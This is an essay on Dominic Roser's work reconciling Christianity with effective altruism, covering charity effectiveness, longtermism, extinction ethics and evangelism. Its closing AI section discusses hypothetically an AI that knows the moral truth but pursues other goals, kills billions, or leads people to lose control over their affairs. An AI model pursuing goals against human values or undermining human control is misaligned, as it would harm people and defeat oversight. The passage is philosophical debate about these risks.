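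None of this requires consequentialism. Roser argues that throwing away such gains is wasteful and shows a lack of compassion, and that it may violate rights if the people who lose out were entitled to the help. Critics of the rights argument say that rights are limits on what anyone may do, not goods to maximise. Roser answers that people already fail to do all they owe and should at least keep the shortfall as small as possible. His climate work similarly sought the least unjust option that people would accept.

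The figures deserve more scrutiny than he gives them. He cites a 2020 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, which examined how far donors underestimate the differences between charities but did not itself measure what the charities achieve. A hundredfold gain also assumes that the donor started with an average charity and that the estimate for the best one is accurate, and the highest estimates in any ranking are the most likely to be too high. But even if the best charity were only five times as effective, switching to it would do more good than tripling the gift, so his argument would hold even if the figures were greatly exaggerated.

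A related problem is that what is easy to measure may not be what matters most. Roser defends crude measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life with health. People who are fed and healthy can also learn, stand up for themselves and look after their families. He compares anyone using such a measure to a pilot in fog with faulty instruments, for whom limited vision is better than none. He used almost the same comparison in 2017 to defend weak probabilities. The comparison works less well for measures that regularly leave out the same things, because their errors all push in one direction.

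Huppenbauer was less impressed by the movement. Its emphasis on efficiency was not new to him, because when he ran a Swiss foundation in the early 2000s, companies refused to give if it budgeted 11% for administration. He acknowledged that effective altruists also look at results, which low overheads don't guarantee. He objected mainly to the movement's impartiality.

Roser finds no simple endorsement of impartiality in the Bible. The good Samaritan helps a stranger from another people, but Paul hints at some priority for fellow believers. Roser argues that the exact ideal hardly matters, because nearly everyone is too partial by any standard. He says that evolution has made people tribal, that they are nice to those who can return the favour, and that their moral habits developed when they could do little for anyone far away.

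Huppenbauer replies, in effect, that people give because they are partial. He had supported missionary societies all his life and felt he would lose part of his moral identity if he had to stop. He asks whether it might be more effective to let people donate ineffectively than to lose them altogether, and he bets that few people who commit to effective altruism are still committed more than five years later. He calls this an empirical hypothesis and has little evidence for it. If he is right, however, it undermines Roser's claim about direction, because urging people to be more impartial could leave distant strangers with less.

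The two also read the same Bible story differently. A woman pours expensive perfume over Jesus shortly before his death, and the disciples complain that the money could have gone to the poor. Huppenbauer calls the disciples the effective altruists of their time and notes that Jesus takes the woman's side. Roser considers the situation exceptional because Jesus adds that the disciples can help the poor whenever they want. Roser's reading fits the text better, but Huppenbauer can still cite the story as an example of an extravagant act that Jesus praises and no cost-effectiveness estimate would recommend.

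### Control and surrender

Roser does see one tension that runs deeper than any of the seven commitments. Effective altruists want to take charge of everything they can affect, while Christians are supposed to let go of control and trust God as children trust their parents. In the book of Judges, God tells Gideon to go to war with only 300 of his 32,000 men, which no general trying to maximise his chance of winning would do. In Mark 4, a farmer scatters seed that sprouts whether he sleeps or gets up, "though he does not know how".

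Roser suggests that God might ask for this because God knows more than people do, some things are God's to decide, overambitious do-gooders need rest, and giving up control teaches trust and humility. He calls these ideas speculative. *Control or surrender*, a shorter version of the argument for a Christian website, leaves out the idea that some things are God's to decide.

Roser gives two reasons for not exaggerating the tension. First, Christians also value planning, initiative and the use of reason, so the tension already exists within their faith. Second, they can ease it by acting like effective altruists while keeping an attitude of trust. He admits that this is only a partial solution, because an attitude taken seriously must make some difference to what people do.

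His other reason is that most people who do not plan their giving are not leaving it to God. They help with whatever need they happen to encounter, or keep supporting what they have always supported. Planning is therefore better than giving without thought, even if entrusting the matter to God would be better still.

That argument is persuasive about the average donor, but it does not help a missionary who has prayed for years about where to serve and now reads that she could do more good elsewhere. For her, the realistic alternative to effective altruism *is* trust in God, and following the estimates might mean giving up that trust. Roser does not say how she should decide.

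### *All the Lives You Can Change*

Roser then took the case to a wider public in *All the Lives You Can Change* (2026), written with David Zhang, a co-founder of the Centre for British Progress, and J. D. Bauman, who leads the community Effective Altruism for Christians. Eerdmans published the book in the United States on 28 April, with a foreword by Lara Buchak, the philosopher of risk, and hopes to reach professionals, church leaders and students. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman describes the intended readers as Christians who badly want to do good but have seen few of the tools for it. He calls the book's core contribution the "translation" of familiar ideas from effective altruism into Christian terms.

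The book opens with Corrie ten Boom, a Dutch Christian who saved some 800 lives during the Holocaust. The first four chapters cover who counts as a neighbour, why giving better can matter more than giving more, how to choose between causes, and evidence and reason "as instruments of love". The fifth is about what holds people back, and the last three cover money, careers and influence, including politics and evangelism. Appendices discuss donations and criticisms of effective altruism.

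The economists who reviewed the 2022 volume found too much about donating money and too little about careers, evangelism, longtermism and the risks of AI. They thought this was partly because of when the workshop was held and partly because contributors relied on philosophers such as Peter Singer and MacAskill. A whole chapter on careers answers one of these complaints, and Riedener's chapter clearly addresses extinction, but otherwise the criticism seems fair.

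Readers choosing between causes are told to ask how large a problem is (importance), how much difference extra effort would make (tractability), and how little others are already doing (neglectedness). Effective altruists often multiply the three to estimate how much good an extra dollar does. The numbers below are invented.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: healthy years gained by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 | 1,000 |
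| Tractability: share of the problem solved by spending 1% more | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Current yearly spending | 1 billion dollars | 20 million dollars |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from an extra million dollars | 0.1% | 5% |
| Healthy years gained from the extra million | 500 | 2,500 |

Problem B is a tenth the size of problem A but fifty times as neglected, so a donor achieves five times as much there. The method is useful because people tend to notice a problem's size and forget the other factors. It does not settle whose benefits count or whether they may simply be added up, because filling in the first row already requires those judgements. In 2009 Roser rejected adding up well-being across generations, and anyone who still agrees with him would have to fill in that row differently.

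The publicity is also less careful than Roser's 2022 chapter. He wrote that better choices can "sometimes" multiply results by a hundred, while Eerdmans promises strategies with results "hundreds of times greater per dollar than traditional charity". Much of the early praise came from people close to the project, including MacAskill and Buchak. Publishers Weekly also reviewed *All the Lives You Can Change* favourably. The reviewer says that the book is mostly about financial aid, but that Roser, Zhang and Bauman acknowledge that money does not always reach the systemic causes of social problems, so they also give advice on voting and careers. This partly answers Muyskens's doubts about charity.

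The book ends with grace, the Christian belief that God accepts people despite their failures. *Start a Book Club*, a guide to a five-week course by Bauman's careers organisation, Christians for Impact, sums up the closing message as "We are not saved by our impact". Roser had made the argument earlier in a blog post, *Demandingness, Grace, and Excited Altruism*, in which he answers critics who think effective altruism must be false because it would make nearly everyone a moral failure. He says Christians already believe that everyone is a moral failure. His reply removes an objection but does not show that any particular demand is justified.

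Critics say that such a demanding morality would crush people. Roser replies that grace lets people admit their guilt and still be happy and full of energy. He thinks most secular moral philosophers have too little to say about living with failure, and that Christians can help effective altruists with this. It is less clear how they can help someone who does not believe in God.

Huppenbauer had a slightly different worry. He feared that people with no idea of a good life outside morality would become "morality machines". Reading online discussions among effective altruists, he found people earnestly debating whether a Sunday with friends was an efficient use of time. They advised one man to work less so that he would not burn out and stop donating, whereas Huppenbauer would have given the same advice so that the man could have a decent life.

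The economists answer that he treats effective altruism as a complete ethics, when it can be one project among several. They concede that this is harder for the roughly 70% of members who identify as utilitarians. Grace may relieve such people of guilt, but it does not by itself give them a reason to enjoy a Sunday for its own sake. In the same blog post, Roser defends rest and relationships partly by saying that effective altruists want people to be "effective, not depressed". This closely resembles the advice that made Huppenbauer sad.

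## Longtermism, human extinction and AI, 2022 to 2026

Roser is more hesitant about longtermism than about the rest of effective altruism. In his 2022 chapter he urges Christians to care more about outcomes, but adds that some outcomes may not be their concern. He suggests that God and humans may divide the work, so that people are responsible for only part of the good they could do. His reasons are that God has his own plans for some areas of life, knows more than people do and has better motives.

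Roser finds a clear biblical command to relieve suffering and oppression, but a less clear one to bring about good beyond that. He raises the possibility that making the whole cosmos flourish and steering the planet's long-term course are mostly God's job. Later in the chapter, he says the same may be true of how long humanity lasts and which individuals receive salvation. He never says that Christians should ignore the far future.

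Some of his remarks favour longtermism. He credits effective altruists with an unusual concern for impartiality between the present and the far future. His complaint about outdated moral habits covers people distant in time as well as in space. In a footnote, he warns that demanding accountability can favour short-term projects, since future generations cannot hold anyone to account.

### How many people should there be?

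The usual case for preventing extinction depends on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Riedener supposes that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. That makes 100 million billion future people, so lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would, on average, be worth a billion lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing such risks.

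The result is very different if merely possible people do not count. Extinction would kill the ten billion people alive at the time, so the same tiny reduction in risk would be worth 100 lives instead of a billion. Extinction would still be a serious matter, because reducing the risk by a whole percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But the case for reducing it would then depend on how likely extinction is and how much anyone can do about it, as with malaria or road safety.

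Roser has two doubts about the larger figure. The first is that maximising may be the wrong approach. He finds no clear support in the Bible for the view that more people are always better. He reads God's command in Genesis to fill the earth as a call for enough people, not as many as possible. The right number may depend on why God created humanity, and it is not obvious that the reason was to produce as much good as possible. In 2009, he and Meyer had left room for a duty, separate from justice, to ensure that there are future people, but Roser does not propose one here.

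His second doubt is that population ethics may be beyond human understanding, in which case people should perhaps leave it to God. He cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who argues that no satisfactory theory is possible. This doubt is weaker than the first. Wars, family policy and climate change all affect how many people will live, so people influence the number whether or not they have a theory about it. Roser also argued in 2017 that a poor probability estimate is better than none. By that reasoning, someone who sees a one in ten chance that possible people count fully should still value the tiny reduction at about 100 million lives. Philosophers disagree about whether moral doubts belong in such a calculation, but Roser does not explain why these doubts should be left out.

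### Riedener's case against extinction

Riedener reaches a much firmer conclusion without needing to add up future lives. He considers only extinction that humans cause and that leaves no other intelligence in their place. He draws on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas to give three reasons why such an extinction would be a moral disaster.

Aquinas believed that people can learn God's purposes from their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a group has a duty to continue. If humans wiped themselves out, they would collectively and permanently fail in this duty and in every other human purpose.

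Riedener's next argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Pride in this sense means reaching above one's God-given place, and Aquinas held that decisions about life and death belong to God alone. In most scenarios of self-inflicted extinction, people lose control of a technology such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or AI. They would have overrated their mastery of it and, in effect, decided the fate of perhaps quadrillions of possible people.

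The third argument is about the value of humanity. For a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies differs in value only by degree from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun. Aquinas thought that humans alone among physical creatures bear God's image, so a world with only the lizard would lack the most valuable part of creation.

Roser's doubts about population ethics barely weaken these arguments. The first and third require humanity to continue but not to be large, and a few million people might be enough. His suggestion that God decides how long humanity lasts can even support Riedener, because if God sets the date, people have no right to bring it forward. Riedener also cites the verse about filling the earth, which may not require quadrillions of people but is hard to reconcile with an earth without any.

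Riedener and Roser disagree about how far believers may rely on God. Riedener points out that Christians stop at red lights and check their brakes even though they think God governs the roads, and he sees no reason to be less careful about extinction. In a footnote, he says that Roser's case for giving up some control implies that Christians may check their brakes a little less often than atheists. He finds this position unstable because he thinks God's existence should call for either full caution or none.

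That is too stark, because people can trust a colleague with some tasks and not others. But Roser has no clear test for which tasks belong to God. If checking brakes is a human responsibility, it is hard to see why preventing nuclear war would not be.

Riedener also makes the strong claim that the duty not to cause extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill. In his view, it does not weaken with distance in time, and people cannot make up for neglecting it by giving generously to the poor. There are also limits on what they may do to fulfil it. For example, they may not kill an innocent scientist to make extinction less likely, though a utilitarian might approve.

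This is persuasive for a government with nuclear weapons, but less so for a nurse who has never endangered humanity and is choosing between a malaria charity and research on extinction. Her donation to research would help prevent harm by others, which people usually consider charity. Riedener treats humanity as a single agent with a single duty, but he never explains how that duty becomes hers, even though he concludes that Christians have strong reasons to donate to such work.

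### Are future people neighbours?

Synowiec asks whether the command to love one's neighbour covers people in the far future. In their introduction, Roser and Riedener report that he says no, and that he thinks people today have neither the knowledge nor the power to treat them as neighbours. Synowiec says something similar at first, but his conclusion is milder. He holds that although people in the far future are not neighbours, people today can still be neighbours to them in a limited way.

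Synowiec's argument starts from the parable of the good Samaritan, which he reads as defining a neighbour as any human being whom one can personally affect. He argues that wealth, technology and research have made it possible to help the distant poor in this way, but that nobody can identify people in the far future or tell what they will need. He imagines great-grandparents who made sacrifices to preserve their mud hut for their descendants. Their efforts would deserve respect, but they would have wasted their resources. He adds that people in 2200 might prefer virtual reality to the Alps. He also denies that shaping the world later people inherit counts as personally affecting them, just as the people who wiped out the dodo did not personally affect anyone alive today.

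The mud hut example shows the risk of guessing at people's tastes, but basic needs such as food and water are easier to foresee, as Meyer and Roser noted in 2009. The dodo is a convenient example because few people today feel its loss. If someone buries toxic waste that poisons a village in 200 years, it seems odd to deny that they affected the villagers, even though nobody could have named them.

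Synowiec does think people can foresee one basic need of future people, the chance to exist. They can therefore act as neighbours by preventing human-made catastrophes. He compares those who exploit the world for one generation's benefit to the robbers in the parable. He also wants Christians to maintain the Church so that later generations have access to salvation, but he does not think the parable requires them to reorganise their lives around future people.

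Calling existence a need is strange, because someone who never exists does not go without anything. The same problem complicates the usual case for preventing extinction. Synowiec makes a more defensible claim when he says that fulfilling duties to people alive now, and to the created world, would prevent many of the same disasters.

### Longtermism and the end times

In *All the Lives You Can Change*, Roser, Zhang and Bauman are more willing to recommend longtermist work. They argue that a great many people may live in the future and that people today tend to neglect them. They also address the worry that such work is pointless for Christians, who believe that God will bring history to an end. Ozy Brennan quotes these passages at length in *Christians and effective altruism* (2026).

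The three authors follow the theologian N. T. Wright, who holds that God's new creation will fulfil human efforts to build a better world instead of replacing them. On this view, work on institutions and policies for later generations is not futile. They also say that Christians who trust God to prevent human extinction do not know how he will do so. He may work through people, as he did through Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. A Christian might therefore reasonably conclude that God is calling her to help prevent extinction.

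Roser's two positions are compatible. In 2022 he suggested that God may determine how long humanity lasts, and in 2026 he and his co-authors suggest that God may do this through human effort. The second idea was not new to him. Riedener thanks Roser for pointing him to the book of Esther, where Mordecai expects the Jews to survive anyway but still urges Esther to try to save them. The schedule in *Book Club* gives the title of the 2026 book's chapter on careers as "For Such a Time as This", a phrase from the same verse.

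However, the 2022 chapter mostly gives Christians reasons to hesitate about longtermism, while the 2026 book encourages them to take part. Roser wrote the book with Zhang and Bauman, so the change in emphasis may be due as much to them as to him.

Reviewers disagree about how well this works. *Book review*, by a non-Christian effective altruist, praises the authors for engaging deeply with questions such as how Christians should think about longtermism. Brennan, an atheist effective altruist, calls the book a good introduction but thinks it is weaker on this topic. Brennan suspects that the authors began with the priorities of secular effective altruists and then looked for Christian arguments to support them.

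The argument from Wright can show that longtermist work is worthwhile, but Brennan is right that it does not show that this work should come first. Malaria and factory farming have no place in the new creation either, so the argument supports fighting them just as much as it supports preventing war between great powers.

### If God rules out extinction

Brennan's main objection concerns counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if one acts and what would have happened otherwise. If God will certainly not let humanity die out, efforts to prevent extinction have no counterfactual impact. The authors reply that God may be using those efforts. But then a doctor in a rich country, who typically makes little difference, could say that God needs her in her particular hospital. Brennan thinks the reply preserves the case for work on preventing extinction "at the cost of effective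 altruism itself".

The story of Esther supports the objection. Mordecai tells her that if she stays silent, help will come from somewhere else. She therefore has a reason to act even though her people would survive without her. Riedener can easily accept this because he argues from duty, but it is more awkward in a book that tells Christians to choose the work that makes the most difference.

But the impact is zero only if God's protection is certain, and the three authors say only that extinction "may never happen". Suppose a Christian is 90% sure that God rules it out. By her estimate, a measure that would otherwise save 100 million lives on average still saves ten million. Riedener doubts that the Bible justifies even that much confidence. After the flood, God promises only that a flood will never again destroy all life, and many other passages predict a terrible end, some of them after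 a war.

Even a firm promise that humanity will survive would not rule out other catastrophes. In Genesis, humanity survives the flood, but only Noah's family is left alive. Someone who trusts in such a promise still has strong reason to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that could kill billions. Preventing the war would be nearly as valuable as it would be without the promise, but there would be much less reason to build a shelter meant only to save the last thousand people.

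Brennan partly anticipates this, suggesting that God might allow civilisation to collapse if that were the only way to stop a pandemic from killing everyone. Christians might then focus on dangers that would force such a trade-off and worry less about asteroids, which God can simply turn aside. Sorting dangers this way takes a lot of guesswork about what an all-powerful God would find difficult.

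Brennan also thinks Christian longtermists should focus more on improving the future than on preventing human extinction. They might save money to donate decades or centuries later, an approach known as patient longtermism, or work to preserve the Church. Synowiec shares this concern for the Church, but he also notes that the Bible tells Christians to be ready for the end at any time, which gives those who take it seriously a reason not to hold donations for centuries.

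### Saving souls

Roser, Zhang and Bauman are more cautious about evangelism. They point out that many Christians experience conversion as a gift from God, not as the work of other people. They add that the results of evangelism are hard to predict or control, and that the Bible calls for much else. They therefore find it plausible that devising strategies for saving souls on a large scale is more God's job than people's.

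Brennan objects that they do not apply this reasoning consistently. If God may use people to prevent extinction, he may also use them to save souls. A Christian is also far less certain whether a particular person will be saved than whether God will let humanity die out unexpectedly. Brennan doubts, too, that evangelism is harder to study than AI safety or the preservation of American democracy.

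This is a good objection to the book, but not to Roser's 2022 chapter, where he said that both the lifespan of humanity and the salvation of individuals may belong to God. The 2026 authors keep the division of labour for salvation and largely drop it for extinction. They could defend the difference by saying that conversion requires a free response, while preventing a pandemic does not. In 2022 Roser had suggested that, if free choice is what matters, Christians should judge missionary work by how widely they offer the faith, not by how many people accept it. But that measure would make evangelism easier to plan, because it is fairly easy to count how many people have heard a message.

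Calculations about salvation give another reason for caution. If salvation is infinitely valuable, even a tiny chance of saving one more soul outweighs any finite good, so a Christian who maximises expected value would never buy a malaria net. In a 2022 footnote, Roser says that comparing salvation with food on the table may be beyond human reasoning, and that God may need to give people practical guidelines instead. Brennan also accepts that Christians must both help the poor and evangelise. A similar problem arises when a tiny chance of saving quadrillions of future lives outweighs everything else, and anyone who refuses to let the salvation calculation decide everything should be wary of this one too.

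### AI

Roser has shown an interest in AI but has published little about it. He lists AI risks among his subjects and sits on the board of Christians for Impact, which includes AI risk among its causes. But his list of publications as of February 2026 had no paper on AI, and his short biography for the new book on the Christians for Impact website mentions the ethics of risk but not AI.

In May 2023, Roser organised a public lecture in Fribourg called "Artificial Intelligence: should we panic?", given by Václav Volhejn, a machine-learning scientist at the Swiss AI safety company Lakera. The announcement, the University of Fribourg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warned that governments and society had not resolved questions of safety, ethics and governance "in the slightest", so responsibility fell on companies. Roser's role as organiser does not show that he agreed with the lecture or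 the announcement, which is unsigned.

One of Brennan's arguments about how Christians should think about AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. Many researchers think alignment is hard because the right goals are complicated and very similar to others that would lead to disaster. Brennan suggests it should be easier if Christians are right about morality. If moral truths are facts about the universe and not about human minds, the right goals differ from all the others in a way an AI might be able to detect.

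This does not follow, because knowing what is right is different from caring about it. An AI could work out the moral truth and pursue something else. Christians should find this easy to believe, since they hold that people often know what is right and do wrong anyway. One reader objected to Brennan's claim and compared superintelligent AI to the Antichrist. Many secular people also believe in objective morality, so even if the argument worked, it would apply to them too.

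Brennan also argues that the case for making AI an overwhelming priority depends on believing that alignment is extremely hard, that failure could kill everyone, and that this would destroy all value. Christians can reject the last belief because they expect a world to come. But they do not usually think heaven makes murder less serious, and an AI that killed billions of people would be a catastrophe whatever came afterwards. Brennan recommends that Christians who do work on AI focus less on extinction than on the danger that AI permanently fixes today's values in place, or that people gradually lose control over their own affairs. These remain problems even if God guarantees that humanity survives.

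Riedener includes AI among the technologies that might destroy humanity, but he sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces humans. His argument therefore does not cover an AI that killed everyone and carried on without them. At the end of his chapter, he imagines humans turning into a non-human AI and leaving humankind behind. He asks whether they would have missed their purpose or fulfilled it, and whether the universe would have lost its most valuable part or gained a more perfect form of reason.

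He leaves these questions open, but his three arguments do not seem to apply equally well. The human species would still have failed to continue. If people had created their successor by accident, they would still have overestimated their control over technology. The argument from humanity's special value is less secure, because Aquinas thought people resemble God through their intellect. A Thomist who believed that an AI could truly understand, and even know the truth about God, would have to explain why it did not bear God's image too.
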